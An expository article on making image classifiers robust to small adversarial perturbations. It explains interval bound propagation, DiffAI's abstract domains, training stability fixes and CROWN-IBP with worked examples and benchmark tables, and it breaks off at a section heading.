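# Interval bound propagation, adversarial training and randomized smoothing as routes to robust neural networks

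## Small perturbations, worst-case training and three measures of accuracy

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, returns a score for each possible class and picks the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network classifies most of a set of labelled pictures correctly. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it.

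Researchers have pursued three main ways to make networks resist such changes. Adversarial training trains the network on the most damaging altered inputs that an attack can find. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every neuron that holds for all permitted inputs, and trains the network so that the output ranges guarantee the correct answer. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it, and uses the vote margin to certify the winning class.

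In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first account of the effect in deep networks. They searched for the smallest change that would move a given image into a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried. The misclassified images lie close to the originals, but in directions that random noise rarely takes. One of their networks for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%, yet tailored changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training set to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

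*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, so depth alone does not explain the weakness. Theorists are still working on an explanation, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt.

### The threat model

Training a network to resist slightly altered inputs, or proving that it does, requires a definition of "slightly altered". In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start by specifying the threat model, which is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make to each input x. This set nearly always consists of all changes whose size, in some norm, is at most a perturbation radius ε, so the altered inputs form a ball around x.

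The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a box in which each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and its ball is round. For images, researchers usually write ε in 255ths because image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255.

A guarantee in one norm provides fairly little protection in the other. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change each one by up to about 3% of the range, for a total Euclidean length of up to 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 excludes a change that large but allows a single number to change by half the range.

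Neither ball matches what looks the same to a person. A slightly rotated photograph lies far outside both, and Mądry and colleagues treat better notions of perceptual similarity as an open direction. Choosing ε also takes judgement. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligible radius makes the test uninformative, while a very large one allows changes that would make a different answer reasonable.

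### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at each training input with the highest loss anywhere in its ball:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label of x, and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the inner maximum is small enough at an input, no permitted change to that input can fool the network.

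A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- m = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.75

The output m is a margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of its rival, so the network classifies the input correctly whenever m is positive. Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.5) and the attacker can perturb it within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, so x1 and x2 each range over [0, 1]. At the unperturbed input, z1 is 1 and z2 is 0, which gives m = 1.75.

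To find the worst point, consider which ReLUs are active, meaning that their input is positive. On this box z1 is never negative, so the first ReLU simply returns x1 + x2. The second depends on which input is larger:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.75 = 2·x2 + 0.75. This is smallest when x2 = 0, where it equals 0.75.
- If x1 < x2, the second ReLU returns zero and m = x1 + x2 + 0.75, which stays above 0.75.

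The exact minimum over the box is therefore 0.75, reached all along the edge where x2 = 0. It is positive, so the network is robust at this input. The two-class cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is 0.16 at the centre and 0.39 at the worst points.

### Why nobody computes the maximum exactly

The calculation above solved a linear problem for each possible on-off pattern of the ReLUs. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by the standards of image classification but still allows up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

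A better general method probably does not exist. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some permitted input produces a specified kind of output is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their argument converts 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With true as 1 and false as 0, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes "a or b or c", 1 − a computes "not a", and the sum of all the clause outputs equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. A fast way to find an input that produces that sum would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

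*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap was in the step meant to force real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. For a small constant t, Katz and colleagues required ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) to lie between 0 and t. But the expression equals 0 at x = 0.5, so that value also satisfies the condition. The repaired result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for such networks over any input region that contains an open set, which includes every box of positive radius.

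Sälzer and Lange's repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible on-off patterns of the ReLUs. Checking one pattern takes only a linear program, which is fast to solve. When the number of ReLUs is bounded, the whole problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time.

Strictly speaking, "NP-complete" describes the search for a counterexample. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that the opposite question, whether a ReLU network keeps its answer over an entire ℓ∞ ball, is co-NP-complete. Papers loosely call both problems NP-complete, and the distinction makes no practical difference. The hardness result also holds for ℓ2 balls, but Wurm's upper bound on the complexity does not carry over, because the constraint on the input is no longer linear.

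All of this concerns the worst network one could build, but a trainer can choose the network. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs in their aircraft networks. Instead of relying on such luck, certified training looks for weights that make the proof easy.

### A bound from below and a bound from above

If the exact maximum cannot be computed, one can bound it from below or above. An attack tries particular points in the ball and returns the one with the highest loss it finds. Because that point lies in the ball, its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps to increase the loss while staying inside the ball. A verifier analyzes the whole ball at once and computes a margin that the network cannot fall below. The loss at that margin is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

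In the example, suppose that an attack stops at (0.2, 0.6), where m = 1.55, and that a verifier can prove only that m ≥ 0.25. The attack shows that the worst-case loss is at least 0.19, and the verifier proves that it is at most 0.58. The true value is 0.39. The verifier's bound is loose, but any positive lower bound on the margin is enough to prove that the classification stays correct under every allowed perturbation.

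Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that reducing a lower bound on the maximum loss doesn't guarantee that the maximum falls, whereas reducing an upper bound limits how large the maximum can be. Adversarial training reduces a lower bound, while certified training, including IBP, mostly reduces an upper bound. This is an advantage of certified training, but it also pushes the network towards weights that the verifier can handle. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the resulting networks generally do far worse on unmodified data than conventionally trained ones.

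The same two sides give the measures that papers report. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the answer correct at every point within the radius; some papers give the verified error instead, which is 100% minus this figure. For one network, one test set and one threat model,

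certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

provided that the attacker may also leave the input alone. Take 1,000 test images, of which a network gets 900 right. If an attack breaks 300 of those and a verifier proves 450 robust, then adversarial accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy 45%. The remaining 150 images are undecided. A stronger attack can only lower the 60% and a better verifier can only raise the 45%, so both figures describe the tool as well as the network.

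### Incomplete and complete verification

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has a counterexample, so a certificate from an unsound verifier gives little assurance. Meng and colleagues describe a trade-off between soundness, completeness and reasonable running time, in which practical tools usually give up one of the three.

Incomplete verifiers compute a fast, approximate bound on the margin. A positive bound proves that the network is robust on that input, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may merely be loose. Some bounds are very loose. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with IBP and applied three incomplete verifiers at ε = 0.3. One certified about 2% of the test images, another 35% and the third 89%. All three figures are valid lower bounds on the network's robust accuracy at that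 ε.

Given enough time, a complete verifier will either prove robustness or produce a counterexample. The usual method, branch and bound, computes a quick bound first. If that fails, it picks a ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, with the unit active or inactive, and bounds each separately. Every split removes one source of looseness. In the two-input example, a single split on the sign of z2 makes both halves linear and the answer exact. In the worst case, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes for Reluplex, the search splits over every combination of activation patterns.

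Verifiers have improved a lot since Reluplex, but Kaulen and colleagues report that hard instances often remain infeasible within reasonable computing limits. The field's annual competition sets a time limit for each instance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. When a complete verifier runs out of time on a test image, that image counts as uncertified, so certified accuracy remains a lower bound on true robust accuracy even with the best tools.

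### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of labelled pictures. The radii below are the common ones, though individual papers depart from them.

| Dataset | Contents | Input size | Usual radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28 × 28 grey (784 numbers) | ℓ∞: 0.1 to 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 32 × 32 colour (3,072) | ℓ∞: 2/255 and 8/255; ℓ2: 0.25 and 0.5 |
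| Tiny ImageNet | reduced photographs, 200 classes | 64 × 64 colour (12,288) | ℓ∞: 1/255 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | usually 224 × 224 colour (150,528) | ℓ∞: 4/255; ℓ2: 0.5 to 3 |

The MNIST radii are much larger than the others. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so even a shift of 0.4 leaves most of the ink and the background on opposite sides of middle grey, and a simple threshold would undo much of the attack. No similar fix works on photographs. ImageNet also has 192 times as many input values as MNIST and 100 times as many classes, so good results on digits are little evidence that a method will work on photographs.

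## The case for interval bounds over a whole box of inputs

Supporters of certified training begin by pointing out that attacks can miss harmful perturbations. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, using a small network and a handwritten eight. They ran 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius that made the network classify the image as a two.

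Adversarial training has the same weakness, whereas an upper bound covers the whole ball. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the upper bound on this loss at some input is below log 2, or about 0.69, that probability is above one half everywhere in the ball, so the network can't predict any other class there. A low enough training loss is therefore a certificate for that input. The certificate doesn't cover other inputs, so each test image needs its own bound, but computing one requires no search.

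This argument only helps if the bound is fast enough to compute at every training step and tight enough to fall below 0.69. Interval bounds are very fast to compute. Whether they are tight enough depends on how the network is trained.

### Passing a box through the network

IBP describes the possible values of each neuron by a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, the centre is the original pixel value and the radius is ε. A linear layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns these into

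new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre passes through the layer like any ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because the attacker can push each coordinate in either direction, so a weight of −3 lets a coordinate move the output as far as a weight of 3 does.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output ranges from ReLU(μ − r) to ReLU(μ + r). The same rule works for any other increasing function, such as the sigmoid. IBP then converts these two bounds back into a centre and a radius for the next layer.

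Each linear layer takes two matrix multiplications, one with W and one with |W|, so computing the bounds takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. Tracking the lower and upper ends directly would take four multiplications per layer. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the training data for a small MNIST network on a single graphics processor. Standard training took 1.5 seconds, IBP 3.5 seconds and adversarial training with seven PGD steps 8.5 seconds. A certified method based on linear relaxation, which bounds each ReLU with straight lines, took two minutes.

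The two-input network from the previous section shows what IBP gives up for this speed. Its input box has centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius (0.5, 0.5). The calculation goes as follows:

- z1 = x1 + x2 has centre 1 and radius 1, so it lies in [0, 2].
- z2 = x1 − x2 has centre 0 and radius 1, so it lies in [−1, 1].
- ReLU(z1) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(z2) lies in [0, 1].
- m = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.75 is at least 0 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25.

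The true minimum is 0.75, so the network is robust at this input, but IBP fails to certify it. IBP's bound on the loss is 0.83, while the true worst-case loss is 0.39.

Every range in the first three lines is exact. The error comes from the last line, which combines the smallest value of ReLU(z1) with the largest value of ReLU(z2). The first occurs only at the input (0, 0) and the second only at (1, 0), so no single input gives both. Since z1 − z2 = 2·x2, which is never negative on this box, ReLU(z1) is always at least as large as ReLU(z2). IBP loses this relation because it keeps a separate range for each neuron, so it treats the two neurons as if an attacker could set them independently.

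Training can close the gap by changing the weights. If we replace the weight of −1 on ReLU(z2) with −a, for some a between 0 and 1, the true minimum stays at 0.75 while the IBP bound becomes 0.75 − a. Lowering a from 1 to 0.5 raises the bound from −0.25 to 0.25, so IBP now certifies the input. Minimising the IBP loss will push a down for this reason. But the new network makes less use of its second neuron, which may have helped distinguish other inputs.

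### Boxes, zonotopes and the DiffAI system

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, came to this kind of training from program analysis. Abstract interpretation, which dates from the 1970s, proves facts about every possible run of a program by following sets of values through it. Their system, DiffAI, does the same with a neural network.

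The method first needs an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes that stand for sets of points. Write γ(d) for the set of points that a shape d stands for. Each operation T in the network then gets an abstract transformer T#, which takes a shape and returns a shape. The transformer is sound if

T(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(T#(d))

The new shape must contain every point that the operation can produce from the old one. It may also contain extra points, which make the bounds loose. Sound transformers remain sound when chained, so the network's final shape contains every output that the attacker can reach. If the correct class has the highest score throughout that shape, the network is robust at the input.

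Boxes are the simplest domain, and following them through the network is the IBP calculation above. Zonotopes are more precise because they keep track of shared causes. A zonotope writes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1], and different neurons can share the same terms. In the example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, which gives

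z1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

z2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2

Subtracting the two lines gives z1 − z2 = 1 + e2, whose exact range is [0, 2]. Boxes would give [−1, 3] because their radii always add, whereas a zonotope's signed coefficients can cancel. A zonotope must still approximate any ReLU whose input can take either sign, so it isn't exact for the whole network.

The extra precision takes much more memory and computation. A box needs two numbers per neuron, while a zonotope needs one for the centre and one for every error term, and each linear layer has to multiply all of them by its weights. If each input value has its own error term, a CIFAR-10 image starts with 3,072 terms.

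The hybrid zonotope is a compromise between the two. It writes each neuron v as

v = c + b·β + a1·e1 + … + ak·ek

where neurons share the terms e1 to ek but β belongs to v alone. With k = 0 this is a box. A larger k preserves more of the dependence between neurons and costs more time and memory, so the user can choose how much precision to pay for.

These calculations use only additions, multiplications, absolute values and maxima, which have a derivative almost everywhere, so the standard training algorithm can compute how a small change to each weight would change the final bound. This is the "differentiable" part of DiffAI, and it allows the bounds to be used for training networks as well as for checking finished ones.

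DiffAI's 2018 results are hard to compare with later ones. Gowal and colleagues left them out of their main comparison because DiffAI had normalised its images differently, so the same nominal ε meant a different perturbation. They report confirming with DiffAI's developers that IBP did significantly better.

### Training a network to fit its boxes

Gowal and colleagues argued that certified accuracy could improve without a tighter bounding method, contrary to the idea behind DiffAI's richer domains and the linear relaxations of the same period. They kept plain boxes, which are loose for an arbitrary network, and changed the training procedure so that the network would adapt until the boxes fitted tightly.

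Gowal and colleagues' first change tightens the bounds at the last layer, which computes a score for each class. They bound the correct class's margin over each rival directly, because bounding the scores separately ignores their dependence on the same neurons. Suppose a neuron h lies in [0, 1], the correct class scores 3h and a rival scores 2h. Separate bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least 0 − 2 = −2. Merging the subtraction into the last layer gives a margin of 3h − 2h = h, which is never negative. The two-input example already bounds the margin directly, since its output is a margin.

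They also replaced the loss. DiffAI had used a hinge loss, which stops rewarding an improvement once the margin is large enough. Gowal and colleagues put the lower bounds on the margins into the ordinary cross-entropy formula:

robust loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j))

Here m_j is the lower bound on the margin over rival class j, and the sum runs over all rivals. Since the loss rises whenever any margin falls, this value is at least as high as the loss at any point in the box. It is usually higher, because no single perturbation lowers every margin to its bound.

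The remaining changes concern the order in which training tackles the problem. The full objective mixes the clean loss with the robust one:

L = κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (robust loss at radius ε)

Training starts in the ordinary way, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. After a warm-up period, ε rises linearly to its target while κ falls to a final value, usually 1/2. The network thus learns to classify individual inputs first, and then to classify correctly across a slowly growing box of inputs. For CIFAR-10, the target was 10% larger than the radius used in testing, because networks trained with a larger radius generalised better.

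The earlier version of the paper, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), measured what each part of the method contributed on MNIST at ε = 0.4. Without the gradual increase in ε, no network trained successfully. The best reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as predicting "one" for every test image. With the gradual increase, the small network had a median certified accuracy of 69.9% over ten runs. Adding cross-entropy alone raised this to 74.3%, merging the last layer alone raised it to 73.8%, and doing both raised it to 75.1%. The large network gained only about two points from both, going from 81.7% to 83.7%, apparently because a bigger network has more freedom to find weights that work well with interval bounds without these additions.

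### The results of 2018 and 2019

The table gives Gowal and colleagues' main results as percentages of the test images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, a complete verifier with a limit of ten minutes per image computed the certified figures, so these figures depend more on the networks than on the looseness of IBP's bounds. The last column gives the best certified accuracy they list from earlier publications.

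| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Clean | After PGD | Certified | Best earlier certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.3 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 89.8 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 80.7 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 98.3 | 89.7 | 85.1 | none listed |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.2 | 54.9 | 50.0 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.5 | 34.8 | 32.0 | 26.7 (at 7.65/255) |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 16.0 | 9.1 | 6.1 | none listed |

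The strongest evidence for IBP comes from the MNIST digits, where it more than halved the share of images that remained uncertified at a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues report that it cut verified error from 78.22% to 67.96%. Their table also lists a closer competitor at 73.33%, although at a slightly smaller radius, so the advance was nearer five points than ten. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), citing Zhang and colleagues, note in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that the 67.96% result also involved some adversarial training with PGD, so it does not measure the effect of interval training alone.

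IBP did worse than an earlier method, which used a linear relaxation, only on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Gowal and colleagues found the earlier method generally more effective when the radius is small.

The ImageNet result, from a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons, mattered mainly because nobody had previously certified any robustness on ImageNet against norm-bounded perturbations. The network certified 6.1% of the images, well above the 0.1% that a network would certify by always giving the same answer. But the same architecture classified 51% of the clean images correctly after standard training and only 16% after IBP, a loss of accuracy that few people would accept.

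Good evidence supports the central claim that networks adapt to the boxes. Gowal and colleagues compared the accuracy certified by plain IBP bounds with that certified by the complete verifier on the same networks. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP certified 91.8% of the images and the complete verifier 92.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 31.6% and 32.0%, so exhaustive search added almost nothing in either case. At 2/255 the gap was much wider, at 44.1% against 50.0%, perhaps because a smaller box does less to push the weights toward values that are easy to bound.

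The 2018 version shows that the first-layer filters of an IBP-trained network are extremely sparse, with most weights close to zero, and concludes that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent. The sparsity matches the two-input example, where the bound tightened as the second neuron's weight shrank.

Comparisons with adversarial training also depend on the network and the attack. With the same set of architectures at 8/255, IBP networks kept 34.8% accuracy under PGD and adversarially trained ones kept 24.1%. But the best published adversarial training used a different network and reached 47.0% against a weaker, 20-step attack. The large IBP network reached 39.9% against an attack of the same length.

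### Deeper networks

If larger networks adapt better, certified accuracy should improve with scale. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, extended DiffAI to much deeper networks than anyone had trained with certificates before, including ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. These are standard image classifiers with roughly 34 and 100 layers, and both have shortcut connections that let a signal skip some layers.

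Gowal and colleagues' IBP schedule and loss no longer worked for an 18-layer network, which ended at 10.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to guessing among ten classes. In very deep networks, the intervals can grow so fast from layer to layer that the bounds overflow before the calculation reaches the loss.

Mirman and colleagues got around this by changing the boxes used early in training. They trained on a small box around a random point inside the permitted ball, and enlarged the box as training went on. Training thus covered points from across the ball before it required robustness over the whole ball. With this change, the 18-layer network reached 28.5% clean and 20.5% certified accuracy.

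They also tested whether richer shapes help, by adding "abstract layers" to a 12-layer network. These layers change the shapes used in the analysis but not the network's calculations. A correlation layer converts some private error terms into shared ones to tighten later bounds, and a decorrelation layer merges shared terms back into private ones to save time. A carefully chosen combination raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6%, but increased the time per epoch from 130 to 220 seconds. A heavier combination took 345 seconds per epoch and reached only 19.2%.

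The next table gives results from the same work for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, together with two smaller convolutional networks that DiffAI also trained.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 0.13 million | 42.6 | 24.9 |
| ConvLargeIBP | 7 million | 46.2 | 27.2 |
| ResNet-Tiny (12 layers) | 18 million | 40.2 | 23.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 million | 32.3 | 22.3 |
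| ResNet-34 | 25 million | 35.1 | 19.5 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.75 million | 36.4 | 21.9 |

ResNet-34 has about 200 times as many parameters as ConvSmall and does worse on both measures. DenseNet-100 has few parameters but 4.5 million neurons, more than any other network in the table, and it also does worse than ConvSmall. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the training recipes differ between rows and the verifier for DenseNet-100 used plain boxes while the others used hybrid zonotopes. But it does show that a large network trained with certificates can still do worse than a small one. Mirman and colleagues suspect that their deepest networks succeed by first learning a small robust network through the shortcuts.

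### Why interval training is unstable at the start

Shi and colleagues traced the instability to two causes, the first of which is present before training begins. In a layer where each neuron has n inputs, the weights start as random numbers centred on zero. In an ordinary pass, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of n. Standard initialisation methods therefore make the weights proportional in size to 1/√n, which keeps the signal steady from layer to layer.

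Interval widths pass through |W|, where nothing cancels, so their sum grows with n itself. The ReLU then halves the average width. To see why, take any interval [l, u] and its mirror image [−u, −l], which are equally likely at the start. After the ReLU, their two widths add up to exactly u − l, so the average is half of it. Putting the two steps together, each layer multiplies the average interval width by

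(n/2) · E|w|

where E|w| is the average absolute value of a weight. Shi and colleagues call this factor the difference gain. For the common Xavier initialisation it works out to √n/4. A layer with 27 inputs per neuron multiplies the widths by 1.3, one with 576 inputs by 6, one with 1,152 by about 8.5 and one with 32,768 by about 45. A network with just one layer of each size would widen its intervals about 3,000 times.

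The robust loss of such a network carries almost no information about which class is correct, and training can diverge or settle on a useless solution. This is why ε must increase gradually. The widths are proportional to ε at first, so a tiny ε keeps them manageable while training reduces the gain. Shi and colleagues describe the long schedules of earlier work as a slow way to find a good starting point.

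The second cause appears during training. A ReLU can be in one of three states over the whole box:

- Inactive: its input is never positive, so its output is always zero and its interval has no width.
- Active: its input is never negative, so the full width passes through.
- Unstable: its input can take either sign, so the output ranges from zero to the upper bound.

Inactive neurons give the tightest bounds, so the robust loss rewards switching neurons off. In the two-input example, subtracting 1 from z2 would make the second neuron inactive across the whole box and raise the IBP bound to 0.75. But a neuron that is always off contributes nothing to the output and passes no gradient back, so it is hard to reactivate. Shi and colleagues found that networks without normalisation accumulated many such neurons, and that a shorter warm-up made the problem worse.

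### A shorter warm-up

The first of their remedy's three parts is a new initialisation that draws weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, which makes the difference gain exactly 1 in every layer, whatever its size.

The second is batch normalisation after every layer. This standard technique shifts and rescales each neuron's input so that its average over a batch of examples is zero and its spread is constant. Centring the intervals near zero keeps most neurons from becoming inactive. Earlier certified networks used batch normalisation in only some layers or in none.

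The third adds two penalties to the loss during warm-up. One applies when the average interval width at a layer exceeds the width at the input by more than a set factor. The other applies when the active and inactive neurons in a layer contribute very unequally to the mean or variance of the interval centres. Both penalties shrink as ε grows and reach zero when ε reaches its target, so the final phase is plain IBP.

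Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a seven-layer convolutional network and 160 epochs of training. They averaged the figures over five runs and used only IBP bounds for certification.

| Training method | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 30.6 |
| With batch normalisation in every layer | 33.0 |
| With normalisation and the new initialisation | 32.4 |
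| With normalisation and both penalties | 33.7 |
| With all three | 34.4 |

Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the total gain. The initialisation has the neatest theory behind it but did not help when added to normalisation alone. Shi and colleagues suggest that it makes the network's outputs vary too little early on, when ε is small and training is close to ordinary training. It does help when combined with the penalties, and they report a larger benefit in deeper networks, where the intervals can grow through more layers.

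The full method took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, while the 3,200-epoch IBP schedule took about 11 hours on four, or 17 times as much computation. The best of the five runs certified 35.0% of the test images, compared with 31.6% for Gowal and colleagues' network under the same IBP verifier. On MNIST at 0.4, the best run certified 89.2% after 70 epochs, compared with 85.0% after 100 for the earlier network.

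On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the method certified 17.6% of the images after 80 epochs, compared with 15.9% for the previous best network, which was trained for 800. The new network's clean accuracy was lower, however, at 25.7% against 27.8%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 48%, also slightly below what Gowal and colleagues had reported. Fixing the unstable start made interval training much shorter and raised certified accuracy by a few points, but the networks still misclassified about half of the unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Instability therefore explains the long training schedules much better than it explains the low accuracy.

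## CROWN-IBP and tighter bounds at an affordable cost

Shi and colleagues stabilised the start of interval training in 2021. Two years earlier, Zhang and colleagues had instead trained on tighter bounds at first and moved to plain intervals later. Their method, CROWN-IBP, gets the tighter bounds from linear relaxation. Linear relaxation alone was too slow for training large networks, so CROWN-IBP uses IBP for most of the computation.

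### Replacing a ReLU with two straight lines

A network with no ReLUs would be easy to bound, because its layers would combine into a single linear function of the input, whose minimum over a box is simple to compute. Linear relaxation lets us treat a ReLU network in a similar way by replacing each ReLU with two straight lines that bound it from below and above over its input range.

The lines depend on the range of the ReLU's input. Suppose we already know that the input z lies between l and u. Active and inactive ReLUs are already linear on that range, so only an unstable one, with l < 0 < u, needs approximating:

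α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). This is the tightest linear upper bound because the ReLU is convex. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is a free choice.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, the linear-relaxation method in CROWN-IBP's name. CROWN chooses α separately for each neuron to minimize the area between the ReLU and the lower line. That area is α·l²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)·u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so one of the endpoints always minimizes it, and CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise.

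An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN's choice of slopes raised the average certified radius by 26% and took less than twice as long to compute. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the lines.

### Working back from the output

CROWN-IBP computes a lower bound on a margin in four steps:

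1. An ordinary IBP pass gives l and u for every neuron.
2. Each unstable ReLU gets its two lines.
3. A backward pass starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLUs. Each ReLU with a positive weight gives way to its lower line, and each one with a negative weight to its upper line. The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in the outputs of the layer before, and the same substitution applies there. This continues until only the input is left.
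4. The result has the form m ≥ A·x + b, where A holds one coefficient for each input value. Its minimum over the box is A·x0 + b − ε·(the sum of the absolute values of A), where x0 is the unperturbed input.

The backward pass resembles backpropagation but computes bounds instead of derivatives. For an ℓ2 ball, only the last step changes, where the Euclidean length of A replaces the sum of absolute values.

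In the two-input network from the earlier sections, m = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.75. The IBP pass gives z1 a range of [0, 2], so the first ReLU is active and simply returns z1. The range of z2 is [−1, 1], so the second is unstable. Its weight in m is −1, so it needs its upper line:

ReLU(z2) ≤ 0.5·z2 + 0.5

Substituting this, and then writing z1 and z2 in terms of the inputs, gives

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.25

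Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum over the box is at (0, 0), where the bound equals 0.25. This certifies the input, which IBP's bound of −0.25 failed to do. The bound is tighter because a larger x1 raises both ReLUs, and the two effects partly cancel in the linear bound. IBP bounds each ReLU separately, as if an attacker could lower one while raising the other.

The bound is still below the true minimum of 0.75. At (0, 0) the second ReLU outputs 0, but its upper line gives 0.5, and this accounts for the whole gap. At (1, 0) the line touches the ReLU and the bound is exact.

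CROWN's bounds aren't always tighter than IBP's. When α is 1, CROWN's lower line falls below zero for negative z, while IBP's lower bound on a ReLU's output is never negative. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that setting α to 0 everywhere removes the problem. Both lines then stay inside the box that IBP uses, so the final bound is at least as tight as IBP's. CROWN's own choice of α doesn't guarantee this, and on networks trained with IBP it can give much looser bounds than IBP does.

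### What the IBP pass saves

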